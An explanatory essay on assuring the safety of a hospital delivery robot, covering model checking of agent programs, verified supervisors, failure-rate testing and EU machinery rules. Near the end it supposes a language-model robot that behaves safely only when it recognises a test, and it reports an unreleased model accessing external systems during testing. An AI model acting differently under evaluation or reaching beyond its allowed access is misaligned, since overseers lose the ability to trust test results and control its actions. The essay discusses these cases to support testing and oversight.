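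The argument matters because no single piece of evidence supports the claim on its own. Suppose the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react to a person and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. From its top speed of 1 metre per second, it needs 0.7 metres to stop, 0.2 before it brakes and 0.5 while braking. If its sensors detect people only half a metre away, it will hit them at about 0.6 metres per second, even though its speed limit and brakes both work.

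Writing down the remaining doubt also means that the hospital's managers will know they have to reopen the case if the hospital later installs glass doors.

### Does it matter what kind of thing the robot is?

If the managers think of the robot as a tool that may malfunction, they will want to know how often its parts fail and what happens when they do. Engineers could wear out a set of brakes, or unplug a sensor mid-trip and check that the robot halts. But these tests would miss an error like the delivery to Ward 1, when the robot misread a handwritten 7 even though all its parts were working.

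The engineers would also have to guard against misjudgements by testing the robot on many kinds of handwriting, including slips that people find hard to read. They would check whether readings it gives a probability of 0.55 are right about 55% of the time, and whether it asks for help with them. They could also tell it that it has misread a slip and see whether it turns round.

A robot could also act irrationally by design. If visitors learned that it always gives way and kept blocking its path, its designers might commit it to never giving way, so that people learn to move. Like a commitment to retaliate, this deters only those who know about it, and a blind patient might not know that the robot was coming. The managers would need a list of all such commitments, with evidence of what triggers each one, how often that happens by mistake and who can cancel it. It is hard to see how any evidence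 could justify a commitment to never give way. A commitment to keep its place in the queue for the lift would be much easier to defend.

The managers don't have to choose between these descriptions, because a robot that can misjudge can also break down. They can collect all the evidence that would matter if any of the descriptions were true. Some requirements also hold on every account, since a patient whom the robot hits is hurt just as badly whether it malfunctioned or made a mistake:

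- It must detect people early enough to stop, and have a safe place to do so.
- Staff must be able to stop it without relying on the program that chooses its routes.
- It should be able to open only the doors and medicine lockers that it needs for its current delivery.
- It must record what its sensors reported and what it did, so that people can investigate accidents.
- A named person must be responsible for it and must review the case whenever the robot or the hospital changes.

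### Proving what a program will choose

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to prove things about a machine's decisions. The method works for programs that store explicit beliefs and goals and choose what to do from a list of plans. The proofs hold whether or not these stored entries are beliefs in any fuller sense.

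Suppose the hospital seals rooms while ultraviolet lamps disinfect them, and the robot has two plans:

- If the goal is to deliver medicine to a room, and the robot doesn't believe the room is sealed, enter the room.
- If the delivery is urgent, take the short cut through room 12.

The engineers want to prove that the robot never chooses to enter room 12 while it believes the room is sealed. With B for "the robot believes", I for "the robot intends" and □ for "at all times", they write:

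□ not (B sealed and I enter)

They then use a *model checker*, a program that explores every possible run of another program. At each step, it tries every combination of reports that the robot's program could receive. Three yes-or-no reports, on whether the room is sealed, the delivery is urgent and the lift works, give eight combinations. The checker follows one combination, then goes back and tries the next. It can finish even if the robot might run for years, as long as the robot's program has a finite number of states.

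In this case, the checker finds a run in which the delivery is urgent, the robot believes that room 12 is sealed, and the second plan sends it in anyway. The checker reports this run to the engineers, who add the missing condition and repeat the check. If the checker then finds no violation, they have a proof covering every combination of reports, including those nobody would have thought to test.

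The checker that Dennis and colleagues use examines the program the robot will run, instead of a simplified model of it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that engineers can run the check before the robot starts work, so it doesn't slow the robot down. They could also translate what they have proved into ordinary language for people who don't read logic. A nurse might then notice that the rule covers room 12 but not the treatment room next door.

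Dennis and colleagues tried the method on satellites, a car's cruise control and robots that search collapsed buildings. One property for a search robot was that if it believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them. For a particular kind of decision, proofs like the one about room 12 rule out the conflict between judgement and action that researchers have looked for in language models.

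### When the robot's belief is false

Engineers traditionally try to prove that nothing bad ever happens (□ not bad). Dennis and colleagues instead try to prove that the robot always believes nothing bad is happening (□ B not bad). They accept this weaker result because the stronger one would require a model of the whole hospital and everyone in it, with many assumptions that its users might never notice. Their approach also resembles how we judge a human operator, by asking whether she decided well given the information she had.

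Even with a correct proof that the robot never knowingly enters a sealed room, it may enter room 12 while the lamps are on if the message that the room is sealed gets lost. Suppose the robot has to respond to such a message twice a day, and the hospital's network loses one message in 1,000. The robot will then enter a sealed room about once every 500 days, with or without the proof.

A robot could also satisfy the rule by discarding every message about sealed rooms, because it would then never believe that a room was sealed. The engineers therefore also need to prove that the robot believes every such message it receives. The checker can prove this, because the message and the belief are both inside the computer, but it can't prove that a message will arrive whenever someone switches on the lamps. To guard against a missing message, the engineers would have to test the network, or fit a switch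 that turns the lamps off when the door opens.

### Trained networks and verified supervisors

Model checking works for the robot's plans because they depend on a few yes-or-no reports. A trained network may have no separate entry for "sealed" that a checker could inspect, and it has far too many possible inputs to try. Even a 10-by-10-pixel image in black and white has 2¹⁰⁰ versions. Engineers can prove some things without trying every image, such as that no tiny change to one particular image would alter the network's answer. But nobody can define a person in a corridor in terms of pixels, so engineers can't prove that the network recognises everyone.

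One response is to leave the complicated software unproved and verify a simpler program that supervises it. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this in *Safe-ROS* for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Standard navigation software steered the robot, while a separate supervisor watched for obstacles. Its only plan was to order a stop when it received a report that something was too close, and then to record that the robot had stopped. Another program passed the navigation software's commands to the wheels, but replaced them with a speed of zero after a stop order.

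The researchers proved that whenever the supervisor believed an obstacle was too close, it would eventually believe the robot had stopped. Using a different tool, they also proved that a model of the program controlling access to the wheels would always obey a stop order. In a simulation, the supervisor often had to intervene, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the safety limit.

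The proofs don't establish how quickly the robot stops or whether its brakes work. The original requirement was for the robot to stop *immediately* when an obstacle was within 5 centimetres. The checker can't express times, so it proved only that the supervisor would *eventually* believe the robot had stopped. With the reaction time and brakes I assumed for the hospital robot, a robot could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving slower than about 0.17 metres per second. Because the supervisor's own plan records that the robot has stopped, the proof would succeed even if the brakes didn't work.

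The proof also didn't cover the 5-centimetre limit. The limit was in the code that turned distance readings into reports, and the researchers replaced that code with a simplified version for the model checker. The proof would have been the same if someone had typed 5 millimetres by mistake. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify the operating system, and that stopping isn't always safe. A nuclear inspection robot might stop beside a hazard, and a hospital robot might block a fire door.

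Other recent work also relies on decisions that programmers have written out. For example, *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a tool for verifying behaviour trees, which organise a robot's possible actions into branches. Such tools could verify the hospital's hand-written planner, but not how the network interprets delivery slips.

### How many deliveries are enough?

Where engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they have to test it. Suppose the robot makes *n* deliveries without injuring anyone. If its true failure rate is *p* and the deliveries are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that we can't reject at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

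(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At 200 deliveries a day, the robot would need the following times to establish different limits:

| Deliveries without an injury | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 4 years |
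| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | about 41 years |

A robot with a failure rate above one in a million would have less than a 5% chance of getting through the 41-year trial of 3 million deliveries without a failure. This doesn't mean that a robot that gets through the trial has a 95% probability of meeting the target. If the robot injures one person during the trial, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the trial would have to last about 65 years.

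A hundred robots with the same software could make 3 million deliveries in 150 days. But if they all work in one hospital and the low winter sun blinds their cameras at the same window, their failures won't be independent. Adding more robots there would also reveal nothing about hazards the hospital doesn't have.

Engineers can run fewer tests if they use separate safeguards. Suppose they show that the camera misses a person in the robot's way less than once in 1,000 encounters, and that a bumper fails to stop the robot less than once in 1,000 contacts. Each result needs only 3,000 trials without a failure. If the two safeguards fail independently, they will both fail in fewer than one encounter in a million.

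The difficult part is making the supervisor independent of the software it checks. A patient lying on the floor might be too low for either the camera or the bumper to detect. In the trials by Benjumea and colleagues, the navigation software and the supervisor used the same laser scanner, so both would have missed any obstacle that the scanner couldn't detect.

### When good test results mislead

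The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests represent ordinary use. Suppose the robot hits someone on one in 100 trips past a glass door, but in the hospital where engineers test it, only one trip in 100,000 passes such a door. In 3 million test deliveries, it would pass about 30 glass doors and have a 74% chance of hitting nobody. If the manufacturer then sold it to a hospital where half of all trips pass a glass door, it would hit someone about once a day.

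Changing the robot can have the same effect as moving it. Once engineers retrain its network, it is a new system, and the old deliveries count as evidence of its safety only if there is good reason to think the change didn't affect safety. If the robot is updated every month, no version will be in use long enough to complete a 41-year trial.

A machine may also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's programmers intended to deceive the authorities, but a trained network could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. For example, a robot that runs on a language model might recognise a test by the invented patient names that engineers use. If it were careful whenever it recognised a test but hurt someone on one ordinary trip in 100,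 it could pass 3 million tests and still be dangerous.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. Engineers would have to make tests hard to tell from ordinary work, and keep checking the robot's behaviour once it was in use. People can also make a test unrepresentative. If staff step aside because they know the robot is being tested, the engineers won't learn what it does when nobody moves.

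### What the rules require

In the European Union, a robot that delivers medicine would probably count as autonomous mobile machinery. The 2023 Machinery Regulation sets requirements for such machines. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop the machine remotely, start it or move it to a safe position, but may do so only while able to see where it is moving. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is inactive, and it must carry out its own safety functions even while following the supervisor's orders. These requirements would rule out a commitment to keep moving that nobody could cancel.

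According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This gives designers a reason to put safety functions in a simple fixed program, as Benjumea and colleagues did. It is less clear whether a network whose weights stop changing after training counts as self-evolving.

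The EU's AI Act has further requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. However, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, moved machinery to a group of products that only a few of the Act's articles cover directly. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, technical documentation and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, says that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

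The amended Act defines a *safety component* as a component that performs a safety function, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property. This definition seems broad enough to cover a misread slip, whether we call it a breakdown or the robot's own mistake. Parts that only make a product more convenient or efficient don't count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The network that reads the slips might therefore count as a safety component, even though it doesn't help prevent collisions.

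The amended Act also lets member states allow tests of high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions, if the manufacturer agrees a testing plan with the relevant authority. This could help engineers get more representative evidence, but they would still have to show that the trial was safe enough to begin.

Standards for industrial robots offer limited help. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the international standard ISO 10218, excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, so the hospital can't rely on it to show that its robot is safe. ANSI, the American standards institute, reports that the new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and a method for measuring the maximum force of some robots. Engineers could borrow both, but they would have to set a lower limit on force, because a push that a factory worker would barely notice could break an elderly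 patient's hip.

### Assurance during training

The hospital can keep its robot in a locked room until the assurance case is ready, but some language models can affect the outside world before release because their developers let them use computers during training and testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports several cases that year in which AI agents exceeded their authority. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal testing. OpenAI then tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

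Feakins and colleagues say the debate about safety cases for the most advanced AI is still at an early stage. Their definition of a safety case concerns whether a system is safe to deploy, but a developer could also write one for a training run. The developer might claim that the model will not affect anything outside its test environment, and would describe the setting by specifying which computers and accounts the model can use.

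Testing can only partly support such a claim, because training keeps changing the model. If the model passes 3,000 tests in the first week, the developer can estimate an upper limit on that version's failure rate, but a later version may be able to do things the earlier one couldn't. The developer would have to rely more on barriers that don't depend on how the model behaves, such as having no connection to outside computers, and would also need evidence that staff would notice if a barrier failed and could stop training in time.
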